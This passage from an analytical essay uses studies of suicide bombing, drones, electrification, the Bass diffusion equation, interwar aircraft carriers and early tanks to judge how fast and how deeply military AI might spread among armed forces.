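| Low | Great | Young or flexible organisations | Uneven, with older organisations late or absent | Suicide bombing |
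| High | Great | Very few | Slowest | Aircraft carrier warfare |

A state that does not adopt a method can instead ally with a state that has, move towards neutrality or find a cheaper way to counter it. Most countries have responded to aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. A map of who owns a weapon therefore shows which states were both able and willing to adopt it.

Horowitz's 2018 article applies the theory to AI. Training an advanced program takes expensive computers, but running the finished program takes far less computing power, and software is easy to copy and share. He expected AI to spread quickly if military programs stayed close to commercial ones, and slowly if the most useful programs came from defence research alone. He also thought that software for sorting drone footage would be easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job, while software that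 helps to manage a battle would need new specialties and promotion routes. On this reasoning, an army could have AI that provides information many years before it has AI that takes action, even if both cost the same.

The theory ranks methods as faster or slower to spread, but it does not say how many years any of them will take.

### The statistical test

Few countries adopted carrier warfare, so Horowitz had to rely on case studies and simple descriptive statistics. Suicide bombing, which he treats as a military innovation by non-state groups, offered many more cases. It also separates his financial and organisational requirements unusually well. The materials for a bomb cost about $150 by one widely cited estimate, but the organisational demands are much heavier, because a group has to recruit people who will certainly die, train them differently and accept losing them.

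In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz began with a database of 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, which removed groups that may have existed only in name. He could not reliably measure how these groups defined their critical task or how much they experimented, so he used a group's age, calculated as 2006 minus the year it was founded, as a proxy for its organisational capital. The Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, scored 37, and Hamas scored 18.

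He then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. With age as the only factor, the coefficient was −0.066, so each additional year of age lowered the odds of adoption by about 6%. After he controlled for the groups' motives, regions and links to al-Qaeda, the reduction was about 5% a year and was still statistically significant.

Nearly all of this effect came from religious groups. The estimated probability of adoption was 50–60% for religious groups up to five years old, 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5% and did not decline significantly with age. Nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt suicide bombing, which counts against Robert Pape's influential argument that foreign occupation drives it.

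Contact between groups also mattered. Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were more likely to adopt suicide attacks, and al-Qaeda had sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly Hamas members, to Lebanon, where Hezbollah apparently trained some of them. Religion was not essential. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, a secular group whose insurgency began just as the tactic appeared, carried out 191 suicide attacks by 2003, more than any other group.

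### What the test may have measured instead

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reworked the analysis in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. They then debated the result with Horowitz and answered him point by point in *Authors' Response* (2015).

Their most damaging objection concerns how Horowitz measures age. His formula gives a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year the same age, 23, as one that formed that year and was still fighting in 2006. His curve therefore compares groups founded at different times rather than following them as they grow older and more bureaucratic. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already well known among militants. These groups may have adopted it because it was prominent, or even formed in order to use it.

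Horowitz replied that his theory concerns whether a group was founded before or after the tactic first appeared in the early 1980s. He also ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped being active. The Gillis answered that the new tests still could not separate flexibility from exposure, since groups founded later also saw more suicide attacks by others. They are right, and this removes most of the support that the age result gives to a theory of organisational rigidity.

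They also argued that size is a better measure than age, because the business research behind the theory mostly describes large firms failing to adapt. They sorted groups into four bands by membership and found that larger groups were at least as likely to adopt as smaller ones. Horowitz objected that the bands were too wide, with one running from 100 members to 1,000, and that size was never part of his theory. The Gillis pointed to a footnote in Horowitz's article suggesting that size might slow adoption. When Horowitz tried different bands, his results were similar to theirs.

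Finally, the original test assumed that every group had reason to want the tactic. The Gillis proposed that groups turn to suicide attacks when they face an army too strong for ordinary attacks. As a proxy for that strength, they used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. Groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt the tactic, and once they included this measure, Horowitz's key variable was no longer significant at the usual 5% level in seven of nine models. The Gillis also found that 76.7% of suicide attacks struck military, police or government targets, which are usually well guarded.

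This alternative also has problems. Horowitz noted that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as bases, which armoured vehicles may do little to protect. He also noted that the vehicle data end in 2001. The Gillis conceded they had not shown that countries with more armoured vehicles also guard their buildings better. Another study, *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* by Braun and Genkin (2014), attributes adoption to collectivism, a cultural emphasis on the group over the individual.

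We cannot tell from suicide bombing whether rigid organisations adopt new methods more slowly, because at least three explanations fit the same 41 adopters. The Gillis accept that organisational obstacles slow many other innovations. Their point about motive also applies to AI. A small country with no hostile neighbour may have no autonomous weapons in 2035 because it has no use for them. A forecaster who blamed rigid generals would then misjudge how quickly countries that want such weapons will adopt them.

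### What drones demand

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), the Gillis went on to study drones, which many people expected to spread easily. They concluded that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France struggled to produce or adopt the three types they examined: drones that loiter over an area and then dive onto a target, drones that gather intelligence, and advanced uncrewed combat aircraft.

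In the bachelor's thesis *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, Bayer (2023) describes an account that divides the difficulty of acquiring and using a military innovation into two challenges. The platform challenge is to design and build the machine, which takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries. The adoption challenge is to use the machine well, which takes trained people, suitable doctrine and supporting infrastructure. An intelligence drone, for example, is of little use without communications links to carry its video and analysts to interpret it. Bayer prefers this account to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, which, in Bayer's view, assumes that a state that spends enough money will get a working innovation.

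In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, a summary for *The Diplomat*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power between countries. The war in Ukraine has since weakened that conclusion. Both sides have used enormous numbers of small attack drones, many built from commercial parts, without much of the industrial base that the Gillis thought necessary. Horowitz's emphasis on unit cost and commercial technology fits these drones better. The Gillis' argument still applies to large, complex aircraft, and to any AI system that depends on secure networks and well-organised data.

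### General-purpose technologies spread late

Ships, bombs and drones are specific products, but Horowitz himself thinks AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology, than like a weapon. Economists generally look for three features in such a technology: it keeps improving, it has many different uses, and it delivers its full benefit only after people change other things around it. Factories, for instance, gained most from electricity after engineers gave each machine its own motor.

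In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly but late. They also expect much of the effect to come indirectly, through industry that can produce more weapons at lower cost.

The first practical dynamo dates from 1866, but even the leading militaries did not widely adopt key electrical innovations until just before the First World War. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s. Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, for firing guns and above all for communication, rather than for the electric rays of destruction that one writer predicted in 1896 would revolutionise war. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. This case resembles handing decisions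 to AI, since a captain who can receive orders at sea makes fewer decisions alone.

Ding and Dafoe also claim that militaries with a strong civilian industry to draw on gain the most. In the years before the First World War, skilled electricians could earn about $100 a month in American industry but only about $40 as army sergeants. The US Army gave up direct current in its coastal forts because civilian power companies had moved to alternating current.

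The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Britain had far more electricity per person and entered the First World War with good military communications. Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imported parts, which the war cut off. The Russian army had sponsored research and trained scientists, and it did well in a few areas such as electric mines, but it could not electrify as a whole. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces listened to the Russian army's unencrypted messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

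Russia was poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe needed to show that electricity was a special case. For comparison, they chose the submarine, which appeared in the same period but had few uses beyond war. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. It had 18 before the war and in 1912 launched the first one built to lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in total, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight in 1916–17. A small group of skilled people could run a submarine fleet, whereas electrifying an army required electricians throughout it.

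The comparison involves only two countries and two technologies. Sinkings also depend on how many ships pass by. The two technologies were not entirely separate, because Russian submarines ran on electric motors underwater. The evidence that electrification took decades is stronger than the evidence for why Russia fell behind.

Horowitz suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe disagree. They compare AI to electricity, which an army could not adopt just by buying one dynamo. They also think that a transformation will take far longer than the ten to twenty years some forecasts give, and that AI will matter more in intelligence, logistics and decision support than in autonomous weapons.

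AI may spread faster than electricity did, because electrification required power stations, cables and new machines, while AI runs on computers and networks that many armed forces already have. The delays from retraining people and reorganising their work seem more likely to recur. A forecaster could reasonably expect most advanced militaries to get AI tools relatively quickly but to change how they are organised slowly.

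### A formula for the speed of spread

None of these theories produces a curve with dates on it. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published an equation for the sales of new consumer goods that does, and researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of adoption:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here *t* is time in years, and *F* is the share of eventual adopters that have adopted so far. dF/dt is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − *F* is the share still to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the yearly rate at which organisations adopt on their own initiative. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much more likely they are to adopt as others do. The sum *p* + *qF* is a hazard rate, roughly the chance that an organisation that has not yet adopted will do so in the coming year.

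Suppose *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38, which are typical values for consumer goods. At first there are no adopters to imitate, and the share of adopters grows by 3 percentage points a year. When half have adopted, the rate is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5) × 0.5, or 11 points a year. At 90% it is below 4 points, because few organisations are left to adopt. The share follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

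Starting from zero, the time until half have adopted is:

*t* = ln(2 + *q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

In the Bass model, *p* measures how readily organisations adopt a method on their own initiative, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate earlier adopters. With *p* at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38, half of the eventual adopters have taken up the method after about 6.6 years. Halving *q* to 0.19 raises this to about 9.6 years, while halving *p* instead raises it to about 8.4 years. In this example, weaker imitation slows adoption more than weaker initiative does.

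A forecaster can use the theories to decide whether to raise or lower the coefficients, but not to set their values. Secrecy should lower *q*, because armies cannot copy methods they do not know about, while training links like those between Hezbollah and Hamas should raise it. High costs and the need for major reorganisation should lower both coefficients. A war could raise both within months, although the equation treats them as constant.

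### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

*F* is a share of eventual adopters, so using the equation requires knowing how many there will be. Call this ceiling *m*, and let *N* be the number of adopters so far. The equation then becomes:

dN/dt = *pm* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*m*)*N*²

While *N* is small, the last term is close to zero. Early data therefore give *pm* and *q* − *p*, but many ceilings fit the same two values. The table shows three imaginary futures in which armies adopt a new AI system.

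| Ceiling | *p* | *q* | Adopters after 2 years | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 armies | 0.06 | 0.41 | 8 | 14 | 47 |
| 100 armies | 0.03 | 0.38 | 9 | 15 | 81 |
| 200 armies | 0.015 | 0.365 | 9 | 15 | 127 |

After three years the futures differ by only one army, and one late announcement or secret programme would hide the difference. After ten years they differ by 80 armies. Forecasters can tell where the ceiling is only when growth begins to slow. In these examples that happens when a little under half of the eventual adopters have adopted, and by then the forecast is much less useful.

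A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling in other ways, such as by asking which armies can afford the system, which could reorganise to use it and which face an enemy that makes it worth having. Adoption capacity theory helps with the first two questions and the Gillis' work with the third. If the answers remain uncertain, the forecast should give curves for a range of ceilings instead of a single curve.

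### Spread is not depth

The Bass equation counts an organisation as soon as it adopts a method, so anyone using the equation has to define adoption. According to an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, aircraft carriers spread further after the Second World War than the ability to fight with them. With AI, counting purchases, daily use or the delegation of decisions would give three different curves for the same armies.

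Suppose 80% of armies use a program that recommends targets, and their officers accept its recommendation without any real check in 10% of cases. If each army makes the same number of targeting decisions, the program decides only 8% of the total. If officers became less careful, that share could double without any new army adopting the program.

Depth can also fall, whereas *F* in the Bass equation never declines, because it counts everyone who has ever adopted. For example, after a strike on the wrong building, a defence minister could order officers to resume checking every target. The army would still own the program and count as an adopter, although it had taken the decision back from it.

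## Aircraft carriers in three navies, 1918 to 1944

Only Britain, the United States and Japan built and operated large fleet carriers between the world wars. In each navy, aviators wanted a say in decisions that battleship officers had always made, such as where to send the fleet and how to attack. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) points out that all three navies had to absorb new technology while budgets shrank and arms treaties restricted their fleets. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped battleships and total carrier tonnage, and the London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers and submarines. Britain began this period with a clear lead in carrier aviation and finished it behind the other two.

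### Britain

A British pilot first landed on the carrier *Furious* in 1917. Air swirling around the ship's superstructure made landings dangerous and led to his death, according to Defense Media Network. *Argus*, which entered service in September 1918, was the first British carrier that could reliably both launch and land aircraft. Britain led the world in carrier aviation at the end of the First World War.

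In April 1918 the British government merged the army's and navy's flying services into an independent Royal Air Force (RAF), which took most of the navy's aviators. For nearly twenty years the RAF and the navy shared control of the aircraft on British carriers. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, directed them at sea, while the RAF controlled policy, aircraft design, purchasing and training, as The Naval Review's *The Dawn of Carrier Strike* explains. In 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who pressed the RAF to put fighters first, gave the navy full control of them. The navy took over in 1939, the year war began.

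Sharing control of naval aviation with the RAF made flying a poor career in the Royal Navy. Officers who wanted to fly usually joined the RAF, which promoted believers in strategic bombing. The navy planned to train 144 of its officers as pilots each year by 1941, up from 24 in 1934, but too few volunteered. It also reserved no carrier commands for aviators, because it thought ships so hard to handle needed expert seamen. When war began, one rear admiral and a few captains and commanders in the navy drew flying pay, according to a count by the historian Geoffrey Till cited in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period* (Tsukamoto, 2016).

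The British navy also misjudged carriers because its own early ones were limited. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997) argues that Britain built them before anyone understood what sustained flying from a ship required. They held few aircraft, and the navy could not afford to replace them. The RAF opposed larger air groups because every aircraft for a carrier meant one fewer for its bomber force. British officers therefore judged carriers by what their own could do, which was to find the enemy fleet and then correct the aim of the battleships' guns, and these tasks needed only a few aircraft.

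The RAF was only partly to blame. For most of the period Britain had no obvious naval enemy to plan against, and it spent heavily on cruisers to protect its trade routes. The Admiralty did not ignore aviation, and Hush-Kit's *Fleet Air Arm myths, No. 4* (2020) points out that the navy had six carriers in service in 1939. But although Britain had adopted the carrier widely, it had not changed how it expected to win a battle.

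### The United States

At the end of the First World War, the American navy had nearly 40,000 people in aviation but no carriers. In 1921 it gained a Bureau of Aeronautics, which William Moffett led until his death in 1933. The bureau bought aircraft, trained pilots and had some influence over their promotion. It also controlled its own money, so it could steadily develop engine starters and arresting gear, the wires that stop a landing aircraft, without defending each item in the yearly budget.

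The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, worked out how to use the aircraft. Students fought simulated battles under rules that the staff kept updating with data from the bureau and aviators. The games suggested that carriers attack in pulses, because their aircraft leave and return in groups, whereas a battleship can fire continuously. In the games, the side with more aircraft in the air at once had the advantage, especially if it struck first, and its best target was the enemy's carriers. By 1923 these results were influencing fleet exercises and ship designs.

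Joseph Reeves ran the college's tactics department. In 1925 Moffett moved him to the experimental carrier *Langley* to try out these ideas at sea. The main obstacle was the time needed to clear the deck between landings. Crews learned to push each aircraft forward as soon as it landed and raise a wire barrier behind it, so the next could land. By 1926 the navy had accepted *Langley* as an operational unit.

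In larger exercises that followed, the carrier *Saratoga* launched a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal in 1929, and *Lexington* launched one on Pearl Harbor in 1932. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes how the official reports on both exercises focused more on operational faults than on what the attacks implied for strategy.

A board that President Calvin Coolidge set up in 1925 decided that aviators should command carriers and naval air stations, and Congress wrote this into law. But hardly any aviators were senior enough to captain a large ship, so the navy offered a short course that qualified older officers as "aviation observers". Reeves took it. The course let battleship officers occupy posts meant for aviators, but it also kept those posts within aviation until younger pilots had the rank to fill them.

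Those pilots rose slowly through the ranks. Aviation's share of naval officers grew from 2% in 1916 to 11% in 1928, and the number of Naval Academy graduates volunteering for aviation doubled between 1926 and 1930, after Moffett arranged for cadets to learn to fly before graduation. But when the Pacific War began, only seven of the navy's forty highest-ranking officers had qualified as aviators or observers.

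### Japan

Japan learned carrier aviation largely from Britain. A British mission trained more than 100 Japanese officers in 1921 and 1922. In 1922 Japan completed *Hosho*, the first finished ship intended as a carrier from the start, according to *The Ingenuity of Imperial Japanese Aircraft Carriers*. Japan set up a Naval Aviation Department in 1927. The Japanese army planned for war on the Asian mainland and the navy for war in the Pacific, so the army posed no serious threat to the navy's control of naval aircraft.

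The Japanese navy's plan for war with the United States centred on one decisive battle. Submarines and destroyers would wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and battleships would finish it off near Japan. The treaties allowed Japan fewer battleships than the United States, so its officers tried to make up the difference with long-range torpedoes, submarines, land-based bombers and carriers. In the late 1930s the navy was building both new carriers and the giant battleship *Yamato*, which cost about 3% of a year's national budget.

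Massed carrier strikes entered this plan very late. In January 1941 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the main fleet, proposed an attack on Pearl Harbor in a private letter. The Navy General Staff did not approve it until 19 October, after a map exercise in September and seven weeks before six carriers launched about 350 aircraft at the American fleet. The attack fit the old plan because it could open a short war that battleships would still decide. Tsukamoto cites a former Japanese naval officer who complained that the planners kept to the battleship plan even after the attack had succeeded. The planners put carriers first only after Japan lost four of them at Midway in June 1942.

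The Japanese navy also limited the number of officers who could fly. It promised to promote nearly every healthy, competent Naval Academy graduate to captain, so taking in many more cadets would have disrupted its system of ranks. It trained sergeants and other noncommissioned men to fly instead. By 1941 they made up about 90% of its aviators, whereas more than 70% of American naval pilots were commissioned officers. Only one vice admiral, eight rear admirals and thirty-six captains in the Japanese navy had trained as aviators.

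As a result, formal and actual authority separated. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers at Pearl Harbor, was not an aviator, and he mostly endorsed what his staff recommended. Commander Minoru Genda, the staff officer for air operations, was so influential that people called the force "Genda's Fleet". Nagumo kept the power to decide but could not easily check the advice he received. An officer who approves every recommendation from a targeting program is in much the same position.

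### The four dates

| Date | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First workable carrier | 1918 | 1922 | 1922 |
| First career path | None before the war | 1925–26 | 1927, but few senior posts |
| Change of doctrine | Not before the war | Mid-1943 | After June 1942 |
| Transfer of authority to aviators | Not before the war | Single carriers from 1925–26; the main carrier force by early 1944 | In practice 1941, through staff officers; formally very limited |

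The American and Japanese navies took roughly fifteen to eighteen years to get from creating a career path for aviators to changing their doctrine. A forecaster should treat these as minimum figures for peacetime, because defeats in battle prompted the change in both navies, and nobody knows how much longer it would have taken without a war. The transfer of authority was still incomplete in 1944, when Marc Mitscher, an aviator, led the American carrier force but reported to Raymond Spruance, who was not an aviator.

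### Before and after Pearl Harbor

By December 1941 the American navy had seven carriers, trained crews and a fast way of handling aircraft on deck, and it had rehearsed surprise attacks from the sea. But it had no settled way for several carriers to fight together, and its official thinking still centred on a battle between lines of battleships. Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, calls it a myth that existing doctrine let the navy simply substitute carriers for the battleships it lost at Pearl Harbor.

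The first year of fighting exposed the gaps. At Midway, dive bomber squadrons attacked without coordinating, and most of the torpedo aircraft had no fighter protection. During the Guadalcanal campaign later in 1942, carriers sailed alone or in loose pairs, launch times clashed, and controllers often failed to direct defending fighters to the right place. The navy lost *Wasp* and *Hornet*. After the battle of Santa Cruz, the captain of *Enterprise* wrote that the fleet urgently needed "a sound doctrine".

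Jones traces how commanders developed a doctrine for operating several carriers together. Frederick Sherman drafted principles for grouping carriers in tight formations, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, encouraged experiments. In March 1943 Admiral Ernest King's staff circulated analyses of the previous autumn's failures, but that spring there was still no definitive guidance for formations of several carriers. The new doctrine, PAC-10, appeared in mid-1943 and let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining the crews. By early 1944 Mitscher's Task Force 58 could attack with a continuous flow of aircraft while radar and a central plotting room guided its defending fighters.

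Part of this system came from Britain, which had fallen behind in attacking from carriers but was ahead in defending them. In 1940 American observers saw British carriers in the Mediterranean use radar and specially trained controllers to direct fighters against Italian bombers. The Americans tested the method in exercises the following summer.

Peacetime work therefore produced the ships, the aviators and the basic techniques, while combat produced the doctrine and organisation for fighting with many carriers. The United States lost the use of most of its Pacific battleships in one morning and had to rely on carriers, which probably sped up the development of this doctrine and organisation. Japan kept its battleships and its old plan for another six months, until Midway. But comparing the two navies doesn't isolate the effect of losing the battleships, because American shipyards were also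 about to deliver far more carriers than Japan could build.

### Obstruction or justified caution

Many historians reject the popular account that battleship admirals blocked the carrier until war proved them wrong. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) questions the idea of a stunning reversal, and Rountree's *The Final Countdown* (2023) argues that the American fleet succeeded by using battleships and carriers together. Battleships protected the carriers and shelled shore defences before landings.

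The technical case for caution was strong in the 1920s. Van Tol notes that bombs of the time could not sink a battleship, and that naval aircraft could not have carried bombs powerful enough to do so. Torpedoes could sink ships, but a pilot who dropped one near a ship with anti-aircraft guns was unlikely to survive. The General Board, a panel of senior American officers, warned that it would be "the height of unwisdom" to change a navy's practice because of theories about untried weapons.

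Aircraft then improved quickly. An American torpedo aircraft designed in 1934 could fly 700 miles with a thousand-pound torpedo. Its successor, designed in 1939, could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds of weapons. This progress was a reason to wait, since a large fleet of aircraft bought in 1935 would have been obsolete by 1940. In 1937 the General Board opposed building up a big stock for that reason. Carriers were also vulnerable, and as late as the spring of 1941 no navy knew how to protect one from a determined attack by another carrier's bombers.

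Some of the caution came from officers who supported aviation. King had qualified as an aviator, yet in his 1939 guidance he warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Reeves commanded the American fleet in the mid-1930s, but van Tol found no record that the Naval War College ran war games with many carriers in those years. This puzzles van Tol, because Reeves was presumably senior enough to get the college to run them. War games needed no extra ships, so the failure to study operations with many carriers is harder to defend than the decision to keep building battleships.

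Geoffrey Till's chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) takes a middle position, concluding that policymakers in all three navies underestimated air power at sea, the British most and the Japanese least. That ranking holds for the start of the war. But the charge of obstruction best fits the Japanese naval staff of early 1942, because they had just seen carriers cripple a battle fleet and still planned around battleships.

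### How the theories score

| Theory | Prediction | What happened | Another explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Navies change when civilians intervene | Congress helped American aviators; British ministers took the navy's aircraft away and later returned them; Japan advanced with no effective civilian control | Treaty limits on battleships pushed navies towards aircraft |
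| Promotion path | The navy that promotes aviators goes furthest | The United States had the most senior aviators and the best carrier force by 1944, but Japan massed its carriers first | American industry could replace its losses |
| Rivalry between services | The threat of losing a mission speeds adoption | True in the United States; in Britain the rival service won and adoption slowed; Japan advanced with little competition | What mattered was whether the navy controlled its own aircraft |
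| Culture | A navy that values experiment learns fastest | Fits the United States and Britain; Japan's rigid hierarchy still produced the leading carrier force of 1941 | The Americans and Japanese had a specific ocean war to prepare for |
| Change from below | Units improvise and others copy them | Explains little before 1941, but much of the new American doctrine of 1943 | Senior commanders asked for the ideas and spread them |
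| Adoption capacity | Rich, flexible navies adopt first | Japan nearly matched American carrier tonnage in 1941 with less than a fifth of the economic output, but could not replace its losses | Japan had a stronger reason to want carriers |

Rosen's theory is that new methods last when specialists can rise to senior rank. It fits the three navies better than the other theories do, though less well than the American case alone would suggest. Japan carried out the first massed carrier strike under two admirals who were not trained aviators, so a navy can evidently use a new method on a large scale before its specialists reach the top, provided that senior officers take their advice. Senior specialists may matter more for keeping the method going after heavy losses. Tsukamoto shows that Japan had too few experienced officer pilots to train replacements quickly, but Japan also lacked factories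 and fuel, so the effect of its promotion system is hard to isolate. Tsukamoto's support for the theory is also not fully independent, since Rosen sat on his dissertation committee.

Posen's theory that militaries rarely change without civilian intervention fits Japan least well, because serving or retired officers held the post of navy minister and civilians had no say in naval promotions. A weaker version, that civilians speed change up or slow it down, is still defensible. Britain is evidence of both effects, because one government decision took away the navy's aviators and a later one restored its control of naval aviation, though too late to train enough new aviators before the war.

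### The carrier as a model for military AI

In August 2023, Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, applied this history to the Pentagon in *How revisiting naval aviation’s lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*. He recommends realistic experiments against a specific opponent, China. He also argues that AI needs leaders who can get things done within the bureaucracy as Moffett did, and he acknowledges that luck plays a part.

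The advice about experiments has the best support. Aboard *Langley*, the US Navy turned an abstract finding from the Newport games into a working routine within about a year, and its failure to rehearse with many carriers hurt it in 1942. The advice about a specific opponent needs qualifying. Planning for war with Japan gave the Americans a definite problem to solve, but van Tol reports that they knew little about Japanese naval aviation and usually gave the enemy in their games the same aircraft as their own. Early technical progress owed more to competition with the British navy, which was friendly.

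Daniels also writes that American naval leaders understood how aviation was displacing the battleship and adapted the force in roughly two decades. But in 1941, two decades after Moffett's bureau was founded, battleships still came first in official doctrine, and Daniels says that Pearl Harbor arguably forced the change. An AI forecast based on his twenty-year figure would therefore include the unstated effect of a world war.

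Daniels is too harsh on Japan. He says that its navy ultimately failed to develop officers with aviation experience, but more than a third of its Naval Academy's 1941 graduates became aviators, and Japan had more senior aviators than Britain. The navy's failure was to train too few officers overall and to give most major air commands to non-aviators. Daniels also contrasts Japan's seven new carriers in 1942 and 1943 with ninety American ones. The American figure looks too high for two years, and most American carriers built during the war were small escort ships. The gap is also stronger evidence of shipbuilding capacity than of which navy understood carriers better.

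Daniels acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI is useful in every service, private companies develop much of it, and a tool that works in one setting may fail in another. He also notes that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office works at the policy level, while the services build most of the tools. In the 1920s, by contrast, Moffett controlled money and training inside the service that had to change, and he could influence promotions there. An office outside the services can pay for experiments and set standards, but it has much less power over which officers become admirals.

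## Tanks and the end of the horse cavalry

The tank threatened to abolish the cavalry as a branch, whereas aviators threatened battleship officers' place at the head of the fleet but left them ships to command. Cavalry regiments scouted ahead of an army, protected its flanks and rode through any gap the infantry opened. By the early 1920s most armies expected aircraft, tanks and trucks to take over much of this work. The British General Staff conceded this in its 1921 cavalry manual. Officers mainly disagreed about the timing, which forecasters of military AI also have to estimate.

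### Britain's early lead

The British army first sent tanks into battle in 1916 and gave them a permanent corps in 1923. In 1927 it assembled an Experimental Mechanised Force of tanks, armoured cars, motorised machine-gunners, engineers and artillery. The exercises impressed foreign visitors, but the vehicles moved at very different speeds and few had radios. The army disbanded the force after its second season.

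In 1926 a War Office committee used a questionnaire to ask 52 officers how much cavalry the army needed. Thirty-three of them were cavalrymen, and the committee told them all to assume that a war in Europe was extremely improbable. Both choices favoured keeping cavalry. On the size of the cavalry division, 17 officers wanted no change, six would have replaced three regiments with armoured cars or machine guns, and four thought the division unnecessary. The committee recommended that cavalrymen keep either a sword or a lance as well as a rifle.

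Its chairman, Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, led the army from 1933 to 1936. He proposed a Mobile Division that would combine the army's tank brigade with cavalry regiments in vehicles. The regiments kept their names and traditions, and in 1936 the War Office decided to give them light tanks, most of which carried only machine guns. The division was not ready to fight when Germany attacked France in May 1940.

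The historian David French blames the delay on a lack of money. In 1937, for example, the Treasury had approved 241 medium tanks in principle but would let the army order only 164. Other historians argue that the wish to find suitable work for cavalry regiments left Britain with too many weak tanks. As late as May 1939, the army's director of military training proposed giving horses to all officers of tank and mechanised cavalry regiments. A lack of money probably explains the delay better than it explains the choice of tanks, although light tanks were cheaper.

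### France and the methodical battle

After the First World War, France abolished its separate tank organisation and gave its tanks to the infantry. The French army planned to fight what it called the methodical battle. The history website Weapons and Warfare describes this as closely controlled attacks in which massed artillery fired first and infantry then advanced in short bounds behind heavy tanks. Commanders were to attack only when the odds were overwhelmingly in their favour.

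Kier attributes this caution to the French army's culture, particularly its officers' low opinion of the one-year conscripts introduced in 1928. She tests this account against two others: that armies choose the doctrine that best serves their own organisation, and that the international balance of power dictates doctrine. She finds that neither alternative explains the French choice.

The timing fits Kier's argument poorly. The army had set out most of the method in a 1921 manual, seven years before the one-year law. Parliament restored two-year service in 1935, yet the army's 1936 manual kept the same basic approach. Kier's defenders can reply that the 1928 law ended plans for an early advance into Germany, and that beliefs outlast the conditions that produced them. But if the belief persisted after one-year service ended, it is hard to test whether one-year service caused it.

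Another explanation for France's defensive doctrine is strategic. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* points out that Germany had about twice France's population and that France did not want its allies to see it as the aggressor. A defensive plan suited both conditions. Porch blames the defeat on poor execution, so he would not need to explain the doctrine.

Only part of the French army resisted machines. In 1935 its cavalry completed a fully mechanised division, at about the time Germany formed its first armoured divisions. The infantry, which controlled most of the tanks, did not get armoured divisions until 1940. Both branches had the same government, the same enemy and soldiers with the same length of service. But the cavalry needed speed for its traditional tasks, while the infantry wanted tanks that would stay beside its men.

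### Germany's armoured divisions

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks and limited its army to 100,000 men. German officers studied other armies' experiments, practised with dummy tanks and, from 1929, secretly tested real ones in the Soviet Union. In October 1935, less than three years after Hitler took power, the army formed three armoured divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. Ten armoured divisions led the attack on France in May 1940.

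Historians disagree about how far this broke with older doctrine. Heinz Guderian, who promoted the armoured divisions and later commanded some of them, presented them as a revolution that his superiors had viewed with scepticism. But "Blitzkrieg" was never an official term of German doctrine. The aim of encircling an enemy quickly and winning a decisive battle dated from the nineteenth century, as did the practice of letting junior commanders choose how to carry out their orders. Most German divisions in 1940 still moved on foot and used horses to pull their guns and supplies.

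German officers seem to have kept their idea of how to win and changed the organisation that carried it out. They put tanks into divisions whose other units could keep up, instead of spreading the tanks among the infantry. If this reading is right, officers will accept AI sooner when it speeds up a plan they already believe in than when it requires a new one.

### The American cavalry

In 1920 Congress abolished the US Army's wartime Tank Corps and gave all tanks to the infantry. Each combat branch had a chief in Washington with great influence over its equipment, training and doctrine. Secretary of War Dwight Davis saw the British experimental force in 1927 and ordered an American version. It assembled in 1928 with tanks from the First World War. The tanks soon broke down, and the army ended the experiment within three months.

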